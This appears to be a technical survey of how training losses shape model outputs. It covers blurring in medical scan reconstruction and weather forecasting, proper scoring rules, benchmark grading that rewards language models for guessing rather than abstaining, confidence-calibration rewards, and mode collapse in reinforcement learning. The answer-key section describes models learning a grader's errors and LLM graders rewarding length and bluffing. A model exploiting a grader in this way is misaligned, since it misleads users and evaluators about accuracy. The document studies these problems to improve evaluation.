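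Xia and colleagues note that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices doesn't mention hallucinations by name. The guidance recommends general measures of diagnostic performance, which cover false alarms and misses. The patch test appears in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, but the test's developers state that their paper is not agency policy. According to White, Shur and colleagues (2025), recent professional recommendations suggest that imaging centres do their own quality assessments.

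A universal ranking may not be possible, because the harm from each error depends on the disease and on what happens next. If missing a lesion is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, further tests are worthwhile whenever the probability of a lesion exceeds 10%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

A training loss can include a judgment about which errors are worse. Mai and colleagues suggest penalizing the dimming of a real lesion more heavily than errors in the background. If the weight is nine to one, the loss is lowest when a lesion with 10% probability is shown at brightness 0.5, compared with 0.1 under ordinary squared error. This would make real lesions harder to miss, but it would also put a conspicuous mark on the 90 of every 100 such scans that have no lesion.

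### What each repair shows a clinician

Software could show the clinician how uncertain the finding is instead of building one threshold into the image. Several posterior samples would show complete alternative images, some with the lesion and some without, so the clinician could see its possible shape and roughly how probable it is. But rare findings need many samples. If the lesion's probability is 10%, there is a 59% chance that five samples all omit it, and a 12% chance that 20 do. Looking through 20 versions of every scan would also take a radiologist a lot of time.

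An *uncertainty map* shows how much each pixel varies across the samples. The 10% lesion would have a standard deviation of 0.3, which stands out against tissue on which the samples agree. A lesion with a 90% probability would have the same standard deviation, so the map needs to appear beside a reconstruction. The map also doesn't show whether neighbouring pixels vary together, as they would for a single lesion, or separately, as they would for noise. *Conformal prediction* can calibrate the range for each pixel using scans whose originals are known. Its guarantee holds on average over similar scans, not for each patient.

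Samples and maps both depend on the model's posterior being right. A network trained without examples of a disease may replace it with healthy tissue in every sample, and the map will then show low uncertainty where the error is.

A *diagnosis-based score* measures how often readers, or a program standing in for them, correctly detect a specified finding, so it can reveal this failure. The score helps a hospital choose software, but a radiologist can't use it to check whether the lesion on a particular scan is real. It also covers only findings that someone chose to test and that appear in the test scans. None of the 263 studies in the review by Mai and colleagues used a benchmark dataset curated for acute stroke or bleeding in the brain.

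## Weather forecasts: from smoothed maps to stated probabilities

Weather forecasters, like radiologists, often have to act on inconclusive data. But forecasters usually learn what happened within days, so they can check their stated probabilities against thousands of outcomes.

GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, is typical of the first machine-learned forecasters that rivalled physics-based models. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next six hours. Its training loss was squared error, which leads to forecasts that blur storms.

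### The double penalty

Suppose a storm with a wind speed of 10 will hit exactly one of five grid cells in a line, and the others will be calm. Given today's observations, the probabilities of a hit, from the first cell to the last, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

A forecast that puts the storm in the middle cell is wrong 60% of the time. Each miss adds 10² = 100 to the squared error in the middle cell, where no storm occurred, and another 100 in the cell the storm hit. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. A forecast of no storm adds only 100, in the cell the storm hits.

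| Forecast | Wind in the five cells | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storm in a cell drawn at random from the probabilities | 10 in one cell | 148 |
| Storm in the most probable cell | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 120 |
| No storm | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 |
| Posterior mean | 1, 2, 4, 2, 1 | 74 |

The smoothed forecast has the lowest error, but its strongest wind is 4, even though a wind of 10 is certain to occur somewhere. An agency that warns of winds above 8 would not issue a warning from this map.

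Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much smoothing is optimal. Suppose the real weather varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast varies with a standard deviation of σ, and the two have correlation ρ. The average squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2ρσ

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast has half the real variation. The formula also holds for each spatial scale if we split a weather map into waves of different lengths. Short waves are harder to predict, especially many days ahead, so they fade first.

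### Lost detail in real forecasts

GraphCast's grid points are a quarter of a degree apart, less than 30 km. Yet Subich and colleagues found that its five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. When they followed the training of a coarser version, the amplitude of temperature patterns about 400 km long quickly fell to match the correlation, then partly recovered as the model learned to predict the patterns.

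The smoothing weakens forecast storms more than it shifts their position. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted the position of Hurricane Ian to within about 125 km but made the storm unrealistically weak. Across the tropical cyclones of summer 2022, its forecast storms became weaker relative to the observed ones as lead time grew. Its forecasts kept realistic extremes of surface temperature but not of wind.

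The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) saw the same loss of detail in its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) compared wind forecasts for one day and ten days ahead. The version of AIFS trained on squared error produced less fine detail at ten days than at one, but ECMWF's physics-based model did not.

### Scoring strength and position separately

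For each wavelength, let A be the amplitude of the forecast, B the amplitude of the real weather and c their correlation. Subich and colleagues split the squared error into two parts:

(A − B)² + 2AB(1 − c)

The first part measures errors in strength and the second measures errors in position. A forecast can reduce the second part simply by being weaker, because A multiplies it. Their new loss removes this advantage by replacing AB with the larger of A² and B²:

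(A − B)² + 2 max(A², B²)(1 − c)

Suppose B = 1 and c = 0.5. Reducing the forecast's amplitude from 1 to 0.5 lowers the squared error from 1.0 to 0.75 but raises the new loss from 1.0 to 1.25. The forecast that minimizes the new loss has full amplitude and the highest achievable correlation, like the stretched estimate Y/√2 in the Gaussian example. Its squared error here is a third above the minimum.

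The new loss is still pointwise, since it compares one map with one outcome, but it can measure sharpness because blur is visible in a single map.

Retraining GraphCast with this loss took about 26 GPU-days, compared with roughly a GPU-year to train a similar model from scratch. The forecast cyclones became about as strong as those in ECMWF's own analyses, and their position errors did not change. Subich and colleagues report that the effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but they define the two figures differently. The first is the scale at which the old model had lost a quarter of its energy, while the second is the scale below which the new model has too much energy in long forecasts, so some of its finest detail is noise.

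ECMWF made a similar trade-off in May 2026, when it released version 2 of AIFS Single, which produces one forecast at a time. Version 2's forecasts are less smooth than version 1's and have slightly larger root-mean-square errors, but Chantry, Clare and colleagues consider them more useful (*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, 2026).

If a single sharp map shows the storm in the middle cell, people in the next cell still cannot see that they have a 20% chance of being hit.

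### Ensembles of sharp forecasts

An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts for the same time, each showing one way the weather could develop. Forecasting centres that use physics-based models produce ensembles by slightly varying the starting conditions and the model. Running several networks trained on squared error does not work as well, because their forecasts are usually too similar.

GenCast, another Google DeepMind system, is a diffusion model guided by the recent weather. It is also trained on squared error, but the error measures how well it removes noise, and the finished map is a random draw instead of an average. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 measures. A 15-day forecast takes 8 minutes.

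A single draw still has twice the minimum squared error, but the average of M independent draws has 1 + 1/M times the minimum, because averaging reduces the variance the draws add. In the storm example, one draw has an average squared error of 148, while the mean of 50 draws has about 75.5, close to the minimum of 74. An ensemble therefore provides sharp maps, an accurate average and a probability for each cell, but it requires running the model many times.

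### Proper scoring rules

To score a forecast that states probabilities, let S(q, x) be the penalty for forecasting the distribution q when the outcome is x. S is a *proper scoring rule* if, whenever outcomes follow a distribution p, no forecast has a lower average penalty than p. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher average penalty than p.

The logarithmic loss, S(q, x) = −ln q(x), is strictly proper. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who states a probability q of heads has an average loss of

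−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of the average loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7. The loss is 0.611 at that point, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. At q = 1 the loss is infinite because tails sometimes occurs. In general, the average logarithmic loss exceeds its minimum by KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and stated probabilities.

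A loss that scores one case at a time can measure a divergence if each output is a whole distribution. The linearity argument still applies, and a policy without randomness is still optimal. That policy is now "always state 70% heads", which gives tails a 30% chance, while "always heads" leaves tails out. The loss is linear in how often the model makes each statement, but not in the probabilities within a statement.

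Language models begin their training with this loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually came next. The expected loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies, and sampling from those probabilities reproduces the variety of the original text. If the model instead had to output a single point to minimize squared error, the best output would be an average of the possible tokens' numerical codes, which may not correspond to any token. Software that always picks the most probable token will still produce monotonous text, but because of how it uses the probabilities rather than because of this loss.

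### Which summaries can a loss recover?

Many users want only a summary of the distribution, such as the expected rainfall or the size of the likely error. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) calls a summary *elicitable* if some pointwise loss makes its true value always the only best answer. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and the median through absolute error.

Other summaries are not elicitable under any loss. Gneiting gives a necessary condition for elicitability, called *convex level sets*. If two distributions have the same value of the summary, every mixture of them must have that value too.

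To prove it, suppose that distributions p₀ and p₁ both have the summary t, and that some loss elicits the summary. Then t has a lower average loss than any other answer a under p₀, and also under p₁. The average loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the losses under p₀ and p₁:

λ E₀[ℓ(x, t)] + (1 − λ) E₁[ℓ(x, t)] < λ E₀[ℓ(x, a)] + (1 − λ) E₁[ℓ(x, a)]

So t is also the only best answer for the mixture, and the mixture's summary must be t.

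Variance fails this test. A temperature certain to be 0 degrees has a variance of 0, and so does one certain to be 10 degrees, but if the two temperatures are equally likely, the variance is 25. No pointwise loss can therefore train a model to report variance alone.

Mean and variance together are elicitable. A model can state a for the mean of x and b for the mean of x², with the loss

(a − x)² + (b − x²)²

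Each part is an ordinary squared error, so the best a and b are the true means, and the variance is b − a². *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) gives the general rule that any one-to-one function of an elicitable summary is also elicitable. The pairs (a, b) and (mean, variance) determine each other, so both pairs are elicitable. The two certain temperatures no longer cause a problem, because their (mean, variance) pairs, (0, 0) and (10, 0), are different.

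A model that outputs error bars should also be trained to output a central estimate. Gneiting gives another example in which the sum of two different quantiles is not elicitable, although each quantile is. A model can output both quantiles, which can then be added.

### The continuous ranked probability score

Temperature and wind speed can take any value in a range, and for these forecasters often use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). Let F(z) be the stated probability that the value will be at most z. If the outcome is x,

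CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ x])² dz

where 1[z ≥ x] is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the squared error of the stated probability at every threshold z. It is strictly proper for a single quantity, such as the temperature at one location.

For an ensemble, the same score has a simpler form:

CRPS = average |X − x| − ½ average |X − X′|

X and X′ are independent random picks from the ensemble. The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome, and the second is a credit for their distance from one another. With heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, large ensembles for the 70% coin have these average scores:

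| Share of members showing heads | Distance from outcome | Credit for spread | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The distances alone favour "always heads", as the right-or-wrong loss did. The credit reverses this by comparing the members with one another.

Training with a large ensemble takes a lot of computation, so developers often use two or four members. In a small ensemble, the standard formula underweights spread because it includes each member's zero distance from itself. With two independent members, the score for the coin is lowest when each shows heads with probability 0.9, not 0.7. The *fair* CRPS leaves out these self-comparisons and is lowest at 0.7. But if one of two members matches the outcome exactly, the other can take any value without changing the fair score. Lang, Alexe and colleagues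 therefore combined 95% of the fair score with 5% of the standard one. For the coin, this shifts the minimum only slightly, to about 0.705.

They used this loss to train AIFS-CRPS, which feeds random noise into the network so that each run gives a different forecast. Each forecast kept realistic detail throughout. For most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It often did worse at and above the 100 hPa pressure level, roughly 16 km up, which the researchers attribute to the low weight of those levels in the loss. For some variables, its forecasts also differed too much from one another.

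### Systems in use in 2026

ECMWF put AIFS ENS, the operational version of this ensemble, into service on 1 July 2025. It produces 51 forecasts at a time on a 31 km grid. At launch, its scores were up to 20% better than those of physics-based models. ECMWF still runs its physics-based ensemble alongside it, on a 9 km grid.

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced version 1 of AIFS ENS and AIFS Single with version 2 and stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and three other outside models. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new AIFS Single predicts wave heights with about 10% less error than the physics-based model. Chantry and colleagues report that some near-surface temperature errors in the Arctic grew by 30% compared with version 1, because the physics-based model that supplies the starting conditions had also changed. AIFS ENS also lost the most accuracy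 there, but its Arctic temperature forecasts still generally beat the physics-based ensemble's when checked against observations.

In December 2026, ECMWF began experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead with a model trained in a similar way. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that the model matches the physics-based ensemble's probabilistic skill from week two to week six.

Record-breaking weather is a harder test, because the training data contain nothing as extreme. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), an earlier study of GraphCast and two other single-forecast models concluded that AI models are structurally limited in predicting unprecedented conditions. More recent ensemble results contradict this as a general claim. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), 39–45% of heat records were above every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble,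 compared with only 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2.

A statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble did equally well, at 9–16%, so a large part of that ensemble's disadvantage could be corrected. The comparison also considers only days when a record occurred, which favours forecasts that tend to be too hot, because their false alarms on other days aren't counted. Proper scores penalize false alarms, and the AI ensembles did better on probabilistic scores too.

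### Right at every location, wrong as a map

Suppose two neighbouring towns always have the same weather, with a 50% chance of rain in both and a 50% chance of rain in neither. One ensemble reproduces this. Another draws the weather for each town independently, so half its members show rain in only one town, which never happens. Both ensembles give each town a 50% chance of rain and have the same expected CRPS there. A loss that averages the two towns' scores therefore has the same expected value for both ensembles, even though only the first gives the right probabilities for the towns' total rainfall, which a flood forecaster needs.

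*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) demonstrates the same problem with sine waves. The "weather" was a wave of known wavelength and random position, and the ensembles were made up of waves of various wavelengths. The CRPS at each location was the same whatever the ensemble's wavelength.

The next-token loss does not have this gap, because a language model predicts each token given the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the logarithmic losses for the tokens add up to the loss for the whole text. If a model forecast the first town and then the second given the first, the correct forecast would have an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the forecast that treats the towns as independent would have 1.39.

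Weather models usually predict all locations at once, so they need some way to keep those predictions consistent with one another. Google DeepMind's FGN trains only on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) at individual locations, but at each step 32 random numbers produce all the variation in its output of 87 million numbers. Neighbouring places therefore tend to vary together. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) found that FGN beat GenCast by an average of 8.7% on forecasts of regional averages. They suspect that, with so few random numbers, the easiest way to get every location right is to learn how the locations are related. But the loss doesn't guarantee this, and some of FGN's humidity maps contained faint honeycomb patterns that matched the network's internal grid.

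ECMWF instead changed the loss to a *multi-scale loss*, which smooths each map, then separately scores the smoothed map and the detail that smoothing removed. In the 2025 experiments by Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, this loss reduced spurious small-scale variation and left forecast skill unchanged. AIFS ENS has used a multi-scale loss since version 2.

The *energy score* replaces the distance between two values in the CRPS with the distance between two whole maps. It is strictly proper for the joint distribution, which guarantees that the true distribution has the best score, but a forecast with the wrong fine texture may score only slightly worse. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, trained models on the energy score and found that it controlled small-scale variation as poorly as the ordinary CRPS did. Losses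 that scored different scales separately produced more realistic maps, and the weight on each scale mattered at least as much as the choice of score. The models were small and used a coarse grid, so larger ones may behave differently.

All twelve losses in that comparison of map detail also scored each weather variable separately, so a forecast whose winds did not fit its pressure pattern could score as well as one whose winds did.

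## Questions graded right or wrong: guessing and stated confidence

A weather forecaster can earn a good score for stating a 30% chance of rain. Most tests of language models don't score stated probabilities. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Even guessing a birthday at random, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". The policy with the best score therefore never admits ignorance.

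In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such *hallucinations*, meaning plausible falsehoods, partly to the first stage of training and partly to the tests developers later use to compare their models.

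### False statements from accurate text

The first stage, pretraining, uses the logarithmic loss, which pushes the model's next-token probabilities towards the real frequencies. Kalai and colleagues show that a model whose probabilities closely match those frequencies will still make false statements, even if its training text contains none.

Consider someone whose birthday appears nowhere in the text. If biographies usually state dates confidently, a model that imitates them will state one too, and it will almost always be wrong. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how common such gaps are from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a sample are one-offs, roughly 20% of new mentions will concern people who are not in the sample. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower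 than

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million, so it approaches 20% only for very large datasets.

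Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives text as tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to the rest. Later training can move a language model toward this behavior, but the usual tests penalize it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still rate that reply below a fair answer containing false statements.

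*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

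### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

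| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, and doing this in the mainstream benchmarks instead of building separate tests for hallucination. The right penalty depends on the use, and developers are unlikely to agree on one. If the question states it, a single model can in principle do best whatever the penalty is, by guessing when there is none and abstaining when it is high.

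A February 2026 experiment tested whether stating a penalty for wrong answers would reward a simple safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30.

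The safeguard also raised every score when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, so the penalty itself seems to provide most of the incentive. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program would score by answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Do models respond to the stated penalty?

The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough. Smaller models may not respond to it at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were reacting to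 the wording rather than following the threshold, which would be easy to miss from the 91% rate alone.

Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, they averaged 0.04. Misjudging what they knew therefore does not fully explain their failure.

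Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained more as the confidence threshold in its instructions rose. Without a stated threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%. But the models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) kept answering as the penalties grew, even when their own stated confidence made abstaining the better choice. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested a penalty as high as 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. According to Moon, the penalties in that paper's prompts only partly changed how much the models abstained.

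*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on stated thresholds had also failed. The standard method rescales the rewards within each group of answers to a question, the same step that can magnify tiny score differences between generated images. Suppose two answers are right and two are wrong. At a threshold of t = 0.5, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. At t = 0.9, they are 1, 1, −9 and −9. Rescaling turns both groups into 1, 1, −1 and −1, which removes the difference in penalty. The size of the penalty can affect the rescaled rewards only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and these were rare.

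He and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, so that large penalties would not destabilize training. When the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate of one model with 4 billion parameters, trained this way, rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is the clearest evidence that one model can learn to respond to different thresholds, though 81% is still well short of the 90% requested at the top setting.

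Better grading may also leave other causes of hallucination in place. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that every language model hallucinates on some inputs, and evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. The proof is less worrying if a model may decline to answer. The raters' preference is a separate incentive that new benchmark scores would not remove.

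### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of deciding whether to abstain, a model can answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a proper scoring rule. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

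p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The part in square brackets equals (q − p)² + p − p², so the average reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence q equals its probability p of being right, and the score is then p². A model that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.64 on average if it states 80% and 0.60 if it states 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

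The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. If the logarithmic loss replaces the Brier score, deliberately wrong answers can again score best, even with the correctness term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. A larger weight on correctness would narrow the range of probabilities where the wrong answer scores better, but Damani and colleagues show that no finite weight eliminates it, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

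The reward is also higher when a model's stated confidence distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right on half its questions and 30% likely on the rest. Stating those figures earns 0.45 on average, while stating 60% every time earns 0.36. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, would be zero in both cases.

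Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the training questions to create real uncertainty.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
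| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, then a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly reduced overconfidence and barely changed accuracy on HotpotQA. Prompting the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty first helped much less, lowering its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

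The third row is a stronger alternative. A second model learned to predict whether the first one's answers were right, which removed most of the error without changing the first model's training. In a similar experiment on maths problems, both approaches had a calibration error of 0.10 and almost the same accuracy, but the separate model was better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Using a separate model requires running two large models.

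The model remained overconfident outside the training domain. When it gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

He and colleagues compared this method with their own threshold training. Calibration was about equal in models with 4 billion parameters, but threshold training led to less overconfidence in models with 30 billion. In practice, their model decides whether to answer, while Damani's leaves that decision to the user or other software.

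### Applying costs during or after training

When some errors are worse than others, developers often build that difference into the training loss. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that this can backfire.

Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. A developer can multiply the logarithmic loss on pneumonia cases by 99. If the true probability of pneumonia is q, the output that minimizes this weighted loss is

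99q / (99q + 1 − q)

This turns a true probability of 1% into 50%, 10% into 92% and 50% into 99%. The developer can instead train on the ordinary loss, which makes q itself the best output, and apply the same formula afterwards. A perfect predictor would give identical results either way, so any difference must come from how well the network learns.

The economists argue that the weights reduce the incentive to learn. For patients whose X-rays suggest a 50% chance of pneumonia, learning to tell which of them have it would reduce the expected ordinary loss by 0.69 but the weighted loss by only 0.06 (with the weights scaled to average 1). The weighted output is already close to its maximum, so finer distinctions hardly change it.

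They tested both methods on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, giving one class at a time 99 times the weight of any other. The table shows averages over five runs. Lower is better for the weighted loss, and higher is better for the decision score, which gives extra credit for correctly identifying the emphasized class.

| Emphasized class | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs afterwards | Decision score, costs in training | Decision score, costs afterwards |
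| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the costs after training gave a lower weighted loss every time, even though the other networks had trained on that loss. The effect on decisions was smaller, with two ties. Leaving the costs out altogether was worse than including them in training.

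These results cover only image classification with one extreme cost ratio, and they don't establish the cause. The economists' explanation is plausible, but weighting also makes training depend heavily on a few examples, which could add noise. Even in their theory, the weighted loss can give a stronger incentive to learn at probabilities close to 0 or 1, so weighting might help on very easy problems.

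Applying penalties for errors after training makes most sense when a model outputs reliable probabilities and its users have different needs. A hospital could change the ratio from 99 to 20 without retraining anything. But the probabilities have to be reliable on the cases at hand. Moon tried a threshold outside the language model, applied to the model's estimate that its answer was true, after adjusting that estimate with graded examples. When the adjustment was based on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, this did worse at t = 0.75 than offering "I abstain" as a reply.

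The penalties for different errors belong in the training loss when the model doesn't output a usable probability. A network that reconstructs a scan, for example, outputs an image, so a developer who wants it to preserve faint lesions may have to give them more weight in the loss. Training with the penalty may also be better when the penalty is severe. Moon cites an experiment in which training a separate language model for each penalty worked better at high penalties than applying a threshold after training.

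### Errors in the answer key

A single penalty treats all wrong answers alike, but Kalai and colleagues point out that making up what an acronym stands for usually does less harm than making up the capacity of a lift. These scores also don't reward giving several different correct answers.

They also depend on the grader, because p in all the formulas above is the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct. Suppose a quiz's answer key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a model has learned enough about such quizzes to put the chance of this mistake at 90%. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues use, answering "Sydney" with 90% confidence earns 0.81 on average. Answering "Canberra" with 99% confidence, which would be honest, earns −0.78. Calibration measured against the same key would make a model that answers "Sydney" with 90% confidence look excellent.

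A model can learn a grader's errors whenever they follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which rewards length and bluffing even in mathematics. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers, because the automatic checker's mistakes can make training unstable. For HotpotQA, they required an exact match with the reference text. A model trained that way learns to state its confidence that its wording will match the reference, which can be low even when its answer is true.

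## Reinforcement learning with one score per answer: the loss of variety

Reasoning models learn much of their mathematics and programming by trial and error. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Many problems have several good solutions, but models often settle on one or two. Researchers call this *mode collapse*.

### Every mix of correct answers earns the same reward

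Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that all policies confined to correct answers are then equally good. The proof takes two lines:

1. The average reward J is the total probability that the policy gives to correct answers.
2. Probabilities sum to 1, so J can't exceed 1, and every policy that gives only correct answers reaches 1.

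A model that always repeats one solution therefore scores the same as one that uses a hundred solutions equally often. Similarly, with the right-or-wrong loss, every mix of guesses about a fair coin had the same expected loss.

Training doesn't move probability from wrong answers to all the correct ones in proportion to their starting probabilities. If it did, the starting model's variety would survive.

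### How training turns indifference into collapse

GRPO, a common form of the group-based training described earlier, reinforces answers that score above their group's average. Correct answers that are already common appear in more groups, so they get more reinforcement than rare ones.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the size of this effect for a simple model with one adjustable number per answer. If answers i and j have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, then

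rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a is the *advantage*, an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Two correct answers both have the advantage 1 − J, so the rate is (pᵢ − pⱼ)(1 − J), and the more common answer pulls ahead.

Suppose the model starts by giving correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 50%. Following the formula exactly, with no sampling noise, gives:

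| Accuracy so far | A's share of correct answers | B's share of correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
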